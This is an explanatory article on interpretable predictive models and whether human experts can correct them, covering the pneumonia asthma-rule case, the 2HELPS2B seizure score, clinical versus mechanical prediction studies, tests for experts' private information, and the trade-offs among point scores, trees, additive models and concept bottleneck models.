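# Using Inspectable Models with Human Judgement When the Model Lacks Common Sense

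## What inspectable models are and what they cannot know

A predictive model is inspectable if a person can read and follow its own calculation, or a stated part of it. Many writers call such models interpretable. Doctors, judges and lenders use them to estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to die or a borrower is to default. The models are usually small, and they contain only what comes from their designers and training data. Their users know much more about the world. Researchers have long hoped that users who can see how a model reaches its answer can supply what it lacks.

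### The pneumonia project

In the 1990s a group of researchers, mostly in Pittsburgh, tried to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the larger of their two sets of patient records, which covered 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of these patients died. The team fitted eight models to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

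One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches records for if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives a sensible example, a rule that puts patients under 23 at low risk if their blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5. But according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the program also found a strange rule that put pneumonia patients with a history of asthma at lower risk of dying than other patients.

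The pattern really was in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that produced the pattern.

The team's most accurate models were neural networks. On the smaller set of records, a network reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. Such models give each patient a risk score, and someone has to choose a cut-off above which patients are admitted to hospital. Each cut-off has a true positive rate (the share of patients heading for a bad outcome who are admitted) and a false positive rate (the share of all other patients who are admitted). The ROC curve plots the first rate against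 the second for all possible cut-offs.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) examines a cut-off at which the network would have admitted 74 of the 79 test patients who did badly and 218 of the 607 who did not. Patients counted as doing badly if they died, had severe complications or, in some cases, were admitted to intensive care. The area under the ROC curve, which covers all cut-offs, is the chance that the model gives a random patient who did badly a higher score than a random patient who did not. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

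The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 probably overstates the network's advantage over logistic regression. Logistic regression scored 0.83 when Cooper and colleagues trained it on 1,200 patients but 0.77 when they used all 1,601, and they suspect that their method of choosing variables caused the drop. The rule learner scored 0.85 on the same patients, which is not significantly worse than the network's score. On the larger set of records, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

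Although the network performed better, the team decided not to use it on patients. Caruana and colleagues report that the team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too. The team knew several ways to repair that fault, such as retraining without the asthmatics or deleting the asthma input, but they worried about faults they had not thought of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Nobody could inspect the network to check. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that a person could set to zero or make positive.

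The story has become a standard argument for inspectable models, and it does show people catching a dangerous error by reading a model. It is weaker evidence that they caught every such error, because in 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a more readable model to the same patients and found similar suspect patterns that the original project had missed.

### Reading a calculation and reading about it

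Inspectability comes in degrees. By the strictest standard, which Lipton sets out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a model is human-simulatable if a person given its inputs and parameters can "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction".

A seizure score called 2HELPS2B passes easily. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin presents it in a set of slides (Rudin (2021)). A doctor goes through six items, giving one point for a prior seizure, two for brief rhythmic discharges in the brain-wave recording, and so on, then looks up the total in a table. Three points mean a risk of 50%, and four mean 73.1%. The table follows a simple curve,

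$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-\text{score}}}$$

so each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. A learning algorithm produced the score, but a doctor can run it with a pencil.

A model's size affects how easily a person can follow it more than its type does. Lipton points out that a long rule list, a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. In the pneumonia project, the rule sets for the larger group of patients had between 90 and 427 rules, and the model combined weighted votes from the rules that matched a patient. No doctor would work through that at a bedside. Yet anyone could read the asthma rule on its own, so the model was partly inspectable without being human-simulatable. Ambrosino and colleagues describe the team's ideal as a model simple enough for a physician to work out on paper. One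 of the project's eight models, with nine variables and ten parameters, came close.

A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The method might draw a heat map over an image to mark the pixels that mattered, or fit a simple linear model that approximates a network near one case. In one system that Lipton discusses, a second model, trained to reproduce human players' explanations, writes sentences about the first model's choices. Such sentences can sound right and still misdescribe what the first model computed. Heat maps have a different weakness, since moving a single pixel can change the map a great deal.

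Even an accurate list of the inputs that influenced a prediction doesn't show how the model used them. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) distinguish explanation from simulation because simulating a model requires both the features and the procedure that turns them into an answer. A doctor who learns only that age and asthma influenced a prediction cannot tell that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

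Writers disagree about whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean the same thing. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats them as synonyms. Rudin (2018) distinguishes them and argues that explaining black boxes, instead of building interpretable models, is likely to perpetuate bad practice. Lipton is more accepting of post-hoc explanations, which he says can be useful and may be the only kind people ever give one another. The difference matters to someone who wants to correct a model, because if an explanation describes a step the model never took, correcting that step will not fix the model.

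Even when people can read a model's actual calculation, they can misread its weights, because a weight describes the world only indirectly, through the model. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who "corrects" a surprising sign may be changing a weight that made sense alongside the others.

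### Three things a model can lack

Common sense here means knowledge that an informed person would use but the model lacks. It can be missing in three different ways.

The simplest gap is a fact about the case that is not among the model's inputs. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts, with good reason, that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, when he has just broken his leg. Doctors treating pneumonia meet milder versions of this problem every day. Cooper and colleagues note in their 1997 paper that the choice between home and hospital also depends on what the patient wants and whether family can help, and neither was in the data. Michael Fine, the physician on the project, said of a related pneumonia model in Relias Media's *When should you admit?* that doctors weigh factors it leaves out, and that he did not see it as a "cookbook".

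A model can also have all the relevant inputs and be unable to express how they bear on one another. Take a linear model of apartment prices:

$$\text{price} = b_0 + b_1\cdot\text{bedrooms} + b_2\cdot\text{bathrooms} + b_3\cdot\text{area}$$

Each additional bathroom adds $b_2$ to the price, regardless of the apartment's other features. People can see that a third bathroom is worth little when there is only one bedroom, but the formula cannot account for this. Later experiments used a similar apartment to test whether people would notice the problem. A modeller could add a term for the product of bedrooms and bathrooms, but apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms are so rare that the data might not be enough to estimate the term's weight precisely.

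The 1997 logistic regression for pneumonia had nine such products, including age times cancer. The 2005 version had none, so a cancer diagnosis had to shift the score by the same amount at age 25 as at age 85.

The asthma rule belongs to a third group, in which the model lacks knowledge of how the data came about. Asthma was an input, and the model could represent its effect. But the records did not show that low mortality among asthmatics resulted from a decision by doctors. Every patient in the larger dataset had been in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthmatics. The ideal remedy would be to assign patients to home or hospital at random, but the same paper rules this out as unethical.

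Those records had other problems. The database stored a zero both for a normal test result and for a result missing from the medical record. It also kept the most abnormal finding from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some values could date from after the decision the model was supposed to inform.

Testing on held-out patients does not expose this kind of error. The asthmatics in the test set had also gone to intensive care, like those in the training set, so rating them low-risk improved a model's AUC. Lipton observes that the pattern would hold until a hospital acted on the prediction and changed their care.

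Unlike a narrow model fitted to a table of records, the large language models of 2026 contain much everyday knowledge, including that asthma is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia. Neither kind of model can use a fact it was never given. Large models also cannot simply take over the work of narrow ones. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the opacity of large models as a legal obstacle in fields such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable decisions.

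### What would have to be true

The case for inspecting a model is that a person can then supply what it lacks. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) says that clinicians who can simulate a model can audit it by checking its substeps against what they know and spotting predictions that come from bias in the data instead of real causes. Rudin similarly says in her slides that doctors can adjust the seizure score using information that is not in the database. Both claims are plausible predictions about how people behave, but they will come true only if three things hold at once.

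The person inspecting the model must have the knowledge it lacks. To recognize that the asthma rule is misleading, a reader needs to know that asthma makes pneumonia worse, and it helps a great deal to know where hospitals send such patients. Someone without that background could mistake the rule for a medical discovery.

The person must notice what the model is missing, and how they can do this depends on which of the three kinds of knowledge is missing. The list of inputs is enough to show that a formula ignores a broken leg, and seeing the calculation adds little. To notice the bathroom problem, the person must look at the form of the equation and think about what it cannot do. To notice the asthma problem, they must find the learned pattern among a few hundred others and read it. It also helped that the asthma rule looked absurd, because a reader would have no reason to question a false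 pattern that matched what doctors already expect.

The person must also correct the model by the right amount. The pneumonia team could change the weight on asthma to zero or to something positive. Zero would treat asthmatics as average patients, when their risk without hospital care is much higher. The doctors knew the weight was too low but had to guess by how much, because hospitals had so rarely left an asthmatic with pneumonia untreated that the records could not supply the true figure.

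The right amount is often zero, so this condition is stricter than it first appears. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. A person has the relevant knowledge in eight of those, notices the problem in five and fixes three. If the same person also wrongly changes four of the 90 correct answers, they and the model together make 11 errors, one more than the model made alone.

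## Establishing whether people know something the model does not

It makes sense to find out whether people know anything the model does not before building a way for them to inspect and correct it. Psychologists have compared people with formulas since the 1920s, mostly ones that a clerk could work out by hand.

### Meehl's warning about broken legs

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, add numbers to Meehl's cinema example. The formula gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the professor is in a hip cast, so nobody would keep that estimate.

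Meehl had used the hip-cast example since 1954, and he worried that clinicians were drawing the wrong lesson from it. The cast is decisive because anyone can see it and everyone knows what it does to a person's mobility. A parole board that sets a formula aside because a prisoner seems sincere has neither advantage, since sincerity is hard to judge and nobody knows exactly how it relates to reoffending.

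Grove and Meehl acknowledge that rare facts could together affect a sizeable share of cases. Each one may be too unusual for a formula's designers to include, but there are a great many of them. However, people remember the overrides that saved them from a mistake and forget the ones that caused one.

### What comparisons of people and formulas show

The evidence comes from studies that compare "clinical" prediction, in which a person weighs the information in their head, with "mechanical" prediction, in which an equation, table or program combines it. In a typical study from 1943, college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades were compared with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors also had several more test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about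 as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

Grove and Meehl summarise 136 studies of this kind, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted the formula or the people as better only if the difference in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the people did better in eight, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. In most of the studies the people had all the information the formula used and more, and they never had less. The eight studies in which people did better did not cluster in any field or profession where people might have had a real advantage.

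*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later reported the full meta-analysis. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than people. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis, while people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. People did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview. This gives some reason to doubt that people will supply the facts a formula lacks, since an interview is where a doctor or counsellor would expect to learn them.

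These studies compare people's predictions with formulas' predictions. Seeing a formula's answer and occasionally overriding it, as judges do with bail recommendations, is a different task. Grove and Meehl argue that the studies' results apply to overriding too. When a clinician and a formula make yes-or-no predictions about the same cases, they score the same where they agree, so the clinician would do better overall if the clinician were right in most of the disagreements. Since the studies show that clinicians do not do better overall, Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' departures from the formula must usually be wrong.

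The argument is valid, but it proves less than it seems to. In a study where the clinician and the model tie, the same arithmetic implies that the clinician was right in about half of the disagreements, and nearly half of the 136 studies were close to ties. Some disagreements arise because the clinician has noticed something special about the case. Others, perhaps most, arise because the clinician weights the ordinary facts poorly or inconsistently from one case to the next. Grove and Meehl admit that good broken-leg overrides could be hidden among these errors, and that they knew of no study that had separated the two.

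A person who starts from the formula's answer doesn't have to weigh the ordinary facts again, and so could in principle avoid the usual errors in weighing them. The old comparisons therefore don't show whether a few deliberate overrides would improve on the formula's results. They do give good reason to expect that frequent overrides would not, and Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians set a high threshold for overriding.

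### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a person overrides it in 50. If 30 of the overrides correct a wrong answer and the other 20 replace a right one, the number of right answers rises to 800 + 30 − 20 = 810. If only 20 correct a wrong answer and 30 replace a right one, it falls to 800 + 20 − 30 = 790. When false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, overrides help only if more than half of them are right.

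Getting more than half of overrides right is harder than it may sound. The rule is wrong in only one case in five, so a person who overrode it at random would be right 20% of the time. To get past 50%, they need a reason for overriding that turns up more than four times as often among the rule's errors as among its correct answers. If the rule were right in 95% of cases, the reason would have to turn up more than 19 times as often. For the professor, with a probability of 0.84, the figure is a little over five. A hip cast easily meets that threshold, but a remark at lunch about feeling tired probably does not.

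Errors rarely cost the same, though. Suppose that missing a sick patient costs five times as much as a false alarm, and let $p$ be the probability that the patient is sick. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $5p$, and acting has an expected cost of $1-p$. Acting is cheaper when

$$5p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

How accurate an override must be now depends on its direction. A doctor who changes "send home" to "admit" needs to be right only a little more than one time in six, while one who changes "admit" to "send home" needs to be right more than five times in six.

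This can reverse the conclusion about whether the 50 overrides helped. If the doctor changes "send home" to "admit" in all 50 cases and is right in 20, that prevents 20 misses, worth 100 units of harm, and causes 30 false alarms, worth 30. The doctor makes ten fewer correct decisions than the rule would have, but the patients are better off by 70 units. If the doctor instead changes "admit" to "send home" in all 50 cases and is right in 30, there are ten more correct decisions, but the patients are worse off by 70 units, because the overrides prevent 30 units of harm from false alarms and cause 100 from misses. Counting correct answers is a poor way to judge overrides unless the two errors are about equally harmful.

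### A test for private information

Comparing a person's accuracy with a model's does not show whether the person knows something the model does not. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which an outcome depends on two variables. The model has data on only one, which it uses perfectly. An expert can observe both, but registers only whether each is high or low, and judges erratically. The expert can easily be less accurate than the model and still have information that no model could extract from the model's data.

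Their test looks for that information directly, by comparing cases that no model could tell apart:

1. Collect past cases, each with the model's inputs, the person's judgement and the eventual outcome.
2. Match the cases in pairs with identical inputs, or inputs as close as possible.
3. Count the person's errors across all the pairs.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgements, so that each case gets the judgement the person made about the other. Count the errors again.
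5. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 1,000, and work out how often the shuffled judgements do better than the real ones, settling ties at random.

If the person's judgements depend only on the model's inputs, plus some noise, it should make no difference which of two identical cases gets which judgement. If the real judgements beat nearly all the shuffled ones, the person must be using something else. In statistical terms, the test checks whether the judgement $\hat Y$ is independent of the outcome $Y$ once the inputs $X$ are known:

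$$H_0:\; Y \perp \hat Y \mid X.$$

Alur, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues including physicians at Yale tried the test on emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The standard tool for these patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, adds up points for blood test results, blood pressure, pulse and a few symptoms and illnesses, to give a total from 0 to 23. A doctor can work it out by hand, so it is human-simulatable. Guidelines classify patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home.

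The records covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The team treated each decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would do badly, meaning they would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of going home. About 42% of patients did badly. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple cut-offs on the score. Its last column applies the five-to-one weighting to the rounded figures in the other columns.

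| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients who did badly: share admitted | Other patients: share sent home | Cost per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% | about 460 |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% | about 430 |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% | about 390 |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% | about 660 |

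The cut-off with the most correct decisions does worst once errors are weighted by seriousness, because it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who go on to do badly. If sending home one of these patients counts as five times as bad as keeping a patient who would have done well, the doctors do worse than the two low cut-offs. If it counts as fifty times as bad, they would do better than all three, so whether the doctors or the model perform better depends on how the two errors are weighted.

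The doctors clearly passed the test for private information. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two did badly. In 42 of those 44, they had admitted the one who did badly. Fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 matched this result. The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make bleeding worse. The score doesn't include them, and a patient's record may not mention them.

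A count of 42 to 2 is unlikely to be luck. But the other 956 pairs contribute nothing, largely because the doctors admitted nearly everyone, so the test shows that the doctors knew something but not that it was worth much. Admission may also partly create the outcome, since a patient in hospital may get a treatment that nobody would have offered at home. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on treatment, and that they could see which discharged patients came back. Both facts reduce the problem but don't remove it. The researchers say that people need private information to improve on a model, but leave open whether anyone can make use of it.

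Another limitation, important for inspectable models, is that the test can detect knowledge of the broken-leg kind but not the knowledge that would have exposed the asthma rule in the pneumonia project. The test would pair asthmatics with asthmatics, so a doctor who knew that the data were misleading and rated all asthmatics as high-risk would get no credit for this and could fail.

### Using people's judgement only where it helps

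The obvious next step is to find out which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion, but the data are too thin for that. The 2,893 patients whom the team used for fitting fell into 669 groups with identical inputs, most of them with only a handful of members. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, get round this by making larger groups. They choose a class of models that someone might realistically use, such as all small decision trees, and look for groups of cases within which no model in the class can predict much. For a group $S$ and a small tolerance $\alpha$, every model $f$ in the class must satisfy

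$$\left|\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(X),\,Y \mid X \in S\big)\right| \le \alpha.$$

Within each group they then fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the human judgement. If the judgement is unrelated to the outcome in some group, the line is flat and the method ignores the judgement there. They prove that if the two are related, the line's squared error in that group is lower than that of every model in the class by at least $4\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2 - 2\alpha$. The proof assumes perfect groups and unlimited data.

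The choice of model class affects what a positive result means, especially for simple models. An expert may do better than every small tree because they know an extra fact, or because they combine the same inputs in a way that a small tree cannot. The method does not distinguish between these explanations. If a slightly larger model could do what the expert does, as with the third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment, it may be easier to enlarge the model.

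*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the same bleeding patients. It used trees with at most three levels of questions, which divided the patients into seven groups. The doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within the groups. But on 724 new patients, adding the decisions to the predictions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant difference.

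They then looked at policies that, for each group of patients, admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the choice to the doctor. One policy consulted doctors in a single group and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who did badly and 53.6% of the others, whereas the doctors on their own had admitted 77.0% of the others. The doctors' contribution to the policy seems small, because admitting everyone with a score above 2 gives 97% and 57% on the full set of patients. The team also picked the attractive policies from 2,187 possibilities by their results on the same 724 patients, which tends to make the chosen policies look better than they are. The policy's 97.4% is below the 99% set in guidelines for such a rule.

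A chest X-ray study by Alur, Raghavan and Shah shows that an opinion can be informative without being very useful. Eight image-reading programs and three radiologists looked for collapsed lungs in 500 X-rays. Overall, the programs and the radiologists did about equally well. But in 148 cases (29.6%), all eight programs answered "collapsed", and in these cases the radiologists' answers correlated better with the truth than any program's.

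The published rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106, for a net gain of one correct answer. The second had a net loss of nine, and the third a net gain of one. The programs score so low on the correlation measure because anything that gives the same answer every time scores zero.

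The radiologists' opinions did carry information. When the first radiologist saw no collapse, the chance that the lung had collapsed fell from 72% to 49%. But if a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is one in six, or about 17%. The chance is still far above that, so the radiologist's opinion should not change the decision. In practice a radiologist might do better, because those in the study saw only the image and could not talk to the patient. However, the study treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth, which may have favoured their colleagues over the programs.

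### When the person and the model make the same mistakes

A second opinion adds less if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first. Byun and Wilder (2026) work out how much less in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. They imagine a person who has an estimate of some quantity, knows how reliable it is, and then receives an AI system's estimate. The person can see how the two estimates relate to each other, but not how closely the AI's estimate follows the truth.

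If the person knew that too, any new information in the AI's estimate would help. Since they don't, they look for a way of using it that cannot leave them worse off on average, whatever its quality turns out to be within the range they consider possible. For estimates with normally distributed errors, such a rule exists only if

$$\gamma < \delta\,(1-R^2).$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest covariance the person considers possible between the AI's estimate and the truth, and $\gamma$ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the truth that the person's estimate accounts for. The largest gain the person can count on is the square of the gap between the two sides, divided by the variance of the AI's estimate.

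Suppose the truth and the AI's estimate both have a variance of 1, the person's own estimate explains 60% of the variation in the truth, and $\delta$ is 0.5. On their own, the person has a mean squared error of 0.40. They can be sure of reducing it to 0.36 if $\gamma$ is 0, but only to 0.39 if $\gamma$ is 0.1. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, which in this example means a correlation of about 0.47 between the errors, no improvement is guaranteed.

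The algebra is the same if the estimates are swapped. A hospital often knows how good its risk score is but is unsure how good its doctors are. In that case $R^2$ describes the score, and the better the score is, the less the doctors' errors can overlap with it before the guarantee fails.

Byun and Wilder also measured the overlap between people's errors and those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two language models from 2025. In forecasts of the results of 43 survey experiments, the errors had a correlation of 0.22, and combining the forecasts cut the error of the adjusted human forecasts by less than 3%. When they prompted the model to reason in a contrarian way, the correlation became negative and the reduction in error rose to about 6%. On a set of 7,383 human forecasts of world events, the correlation was 0.96 and combining the forecasts did not reduce the error. The 0.96 is somewhat suspect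 because the raw human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.51, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25.

A doctor at the bedside probably shares fewer errors with a nine-item bleeding score than a forecaster shares with a large language model that has read the same news. But the doctor could share more of the score's errors if they see the score before forming an opinion and drift towards it.

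### Deciding whether joint use is worth attempting

A team with a model and a group of experts can check most of this against past cases before it builds anything.

1. **Fix the costs.** Decide how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and work out the threshold for acting. Do this before looking at any results.
2. **Collect independent judgements.** Ask the experts to judge cases without seeing the model's answer, and to note their reasons. If only old decisions are available, check whether those decisions could have changed the outcomes.
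3. **Compare like with like.** Among cases with the same inputs, or at least the same score, see whether the experts' judgements still predict the outcome. If they don't, there is little point in inviting overrides. The exception is when the experts distrust the data themselves, as they should have done with asthma. Then the job is to repair the model.
4. **Read the reasons.** If the same fact keeps coming up, such as blood thinners, add it to the model as an input. Grove and Meehl note that a formula can even include a clinician's own rating. That leaves overrides for facts that are too rare or too varied to record.
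5. **Try the overrides on new cases.** Count how many decisions would change, add up the costs, and compare the total with that of the model alone at its best cut-off.

The last step needs more cases than people tend to expect. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 30 of 50 overrides right about one time in ten, so that result is only weak evidence that the experts know something the model does not. A team needs about 150 overrides to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 60% from coin-tossing at the usual 5% significance level. If the experts override one case in 20, the team would need to follow about 3,000 cases.

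## Choosing a model whose steps people can check

Once a team knows that its experts have something to add, it has to choose a type of model. With each type, people can compare something different with their own knowledge: the points for a symptom, a question in a decision tree, a curve for a blood test, a named feature of an image, or an old case that resembles the new one.

### A point score worked by hand

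2HELPS2B, the seizure score that a doctor can work out with a pencil, is a point score. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes RiskSLIM, the algorithm that produced it. For each patient $i$ the score is $s_i = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_{ij}$, where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if item $j$ applies and 0 if it doesn't, and the predicted risk is $1/(1+e^{-s_i})$. The algorithm looks for the whole numbers $b_j$ that minimise

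$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + \lambda\cdot(\text{number of items with points}),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for patients who had a seizure and −1 for the others. The first part is small when the patients who had seizures get high scores and the others get low ones. The second part adds a charge $\lambda$ per item, so the algorithm keeps an item only if it improves the fit enough.

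Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, ran it on 5,427 long brain-wave recordings (EEGs) from three hospitals, with a limit of six items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Periodic discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or independent periodic discharges on both sides | 1 |
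| Any earlier seizure | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |

For example, a patient with a brain haemorrhage had a twitching arm this morning, and the EEG shows periodic discharges on one side. The twitching counts as a probable earlier seizure, which adds one point, and the discharges add another. The total of 2 gives a risk of $1/(1+e^{3-2})$, or 27%. If the discharges sped up to more than two per second, the total would be 3 and the risk 50%.

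Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, checked these risks in 2,111 new patients.

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Had seizures, 2017 patients | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Had seizures, 2020 patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

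The predictions are generally accurate, but the true figure was the same, 34%, at two points. A doctor treating this patient should think of the risk as about one in three.

The haemorrhage added no points to the score. Anyone who reads the six items can see this, and can see that the score also ignores sedation, coma and the patient's other drugs. It is harder to tell which omissions matter. In the 2017 data, 12% of patients with a haemorrhage inside the brain had seizures, about the average, so leaving it out does little harm. Patients with brain tumours had seizures in 19% of cases, though the EEG items may already capture some of that extra risk.

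Coma is a poor reason for a doctor to raise the score's estimate of seizure risk. An earlier study by some of the same researchers linked coma to seizures, but the 2020 data showed no significant link. Struck and colleagues suggest that coma may predict seizures largely because comatose patients tend to have the abnormal EEG patterns that the score already counts. A doctor who also raised the risk for coma would be counting the same evidence twice. Sedation is a better reason to adjust the estimate. The researchers found no significant effect of sedatives either, but they advise keeping propofol and midazolam to a minimum during the recording. Both drugs suppress seizures, so they may partly account for a quiet EEG.

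The list of points does not show how the researchers collected and coded the data. In the 2020 study, they treated any finding that the records did not mention as absent. Both studies covered only patients whose doctors had ordered a long recording, and the second excluded patients whose EEG was done to judge their prospects after a cardiac arrest. Doctors have since tried the score on routine EEGs, as in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, but the six items do not show that the score was developed from longer recordings.

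### Trees, curves, concepts and stored cases

A **decision tree** asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. A rule list is a tree with one long branch. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the quantity that an ideal algorithm for either would minimise:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i] + \lambda\cdot\text{size}(f).$$

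The first part is the share of training cases that the tree $f$ gets wrong. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so removes at least one error per hundred cases.

One such algorithm, CORELS, produced a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use and that has more than 130 inputs.

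Unlike a point score, a tree can make the effect of one fact depend on another. In this tree, two prior offences count against a 22-year-old but not a 40-year-old. But predictions can change abruptly, as they do when a person with two prior offences turns 24. Readers also have to remember that each rule applies only to people the earlier rules didn't cover.

An **additive model** replaces the points with curves:

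$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k).$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve, such as risk against age, and each $f_{jk}$ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. Most models include only a few pairs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a point score is a special case of a linear model, which is a special case of an additive model. A person can check each curve separately, and even redraw it before anyone uses the model, but few people could combine all the curves in their head. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data has 56 plots.

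Pair terms are harder to read than single-input terms, and 40 inputs have 780 possible pairs. *BAM* (2026) restricts every pair term to a simple formula. The resulting models are about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs, but slightly less accurate than models with unrestricted pairs.

A **concept bottleneck model** suits images, where the raw inputs are pixels and a curve for each would be useless. It works in two stages,

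$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

For a knee X-ray $x$, the network $g$ might estimate concepts $\hat c$ such as the size of bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, and a simple formula $f$ would turn these into an arthritis grade. A radiologist can check each estimate against the image, correct any that are wrong, and have the model recompute the grade. But $g$ is an ordinary neural network, so nobody can follow how it arrived at "large bone spur", and its estimate of spur size may also carry information about other things.

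**Models that use stored cases** compare the new case with old ones. The simplest finds the $k$ most similar past cases and averages their outcomes. Rudin describes a network by Chen, Li and colleagues that does something similar with parts of images. During training it stores typical parts, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new photograph, it scores each species $c$ by

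$$\text{score}_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\cdot \text{similarity}(x, p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is a stored part and the similarity is that of the best match anywhere in the photograph. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. The user sees which parts matched and how much each match counted. The network has learned its own measure of similarity, however, so a birdwatcher cannot tell whether two throats matched because of their markings or because of the lighting.

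The forms therefore differ in which gaps in a model's knowledge a person is likely to notice:

| Form | A fact outside the inputs | How inputs bear on one another | How the data came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point score | Easy, from a short list | Easy to see that each item always adds the same points | Only if an item's points look odd |
| Small tree | Easy | Possible, by comparing branches | Only if a branch looks odd |
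| Additive model | Fairly easy, from a longer list | Shown for the chosen pairs, easy to miss for others | Only if a curve looks odd |
| Concept bottleneck | Easy if the fact is a missing concept | Depends on the second stage | Hard, because the concept labels may themselves be wrong |
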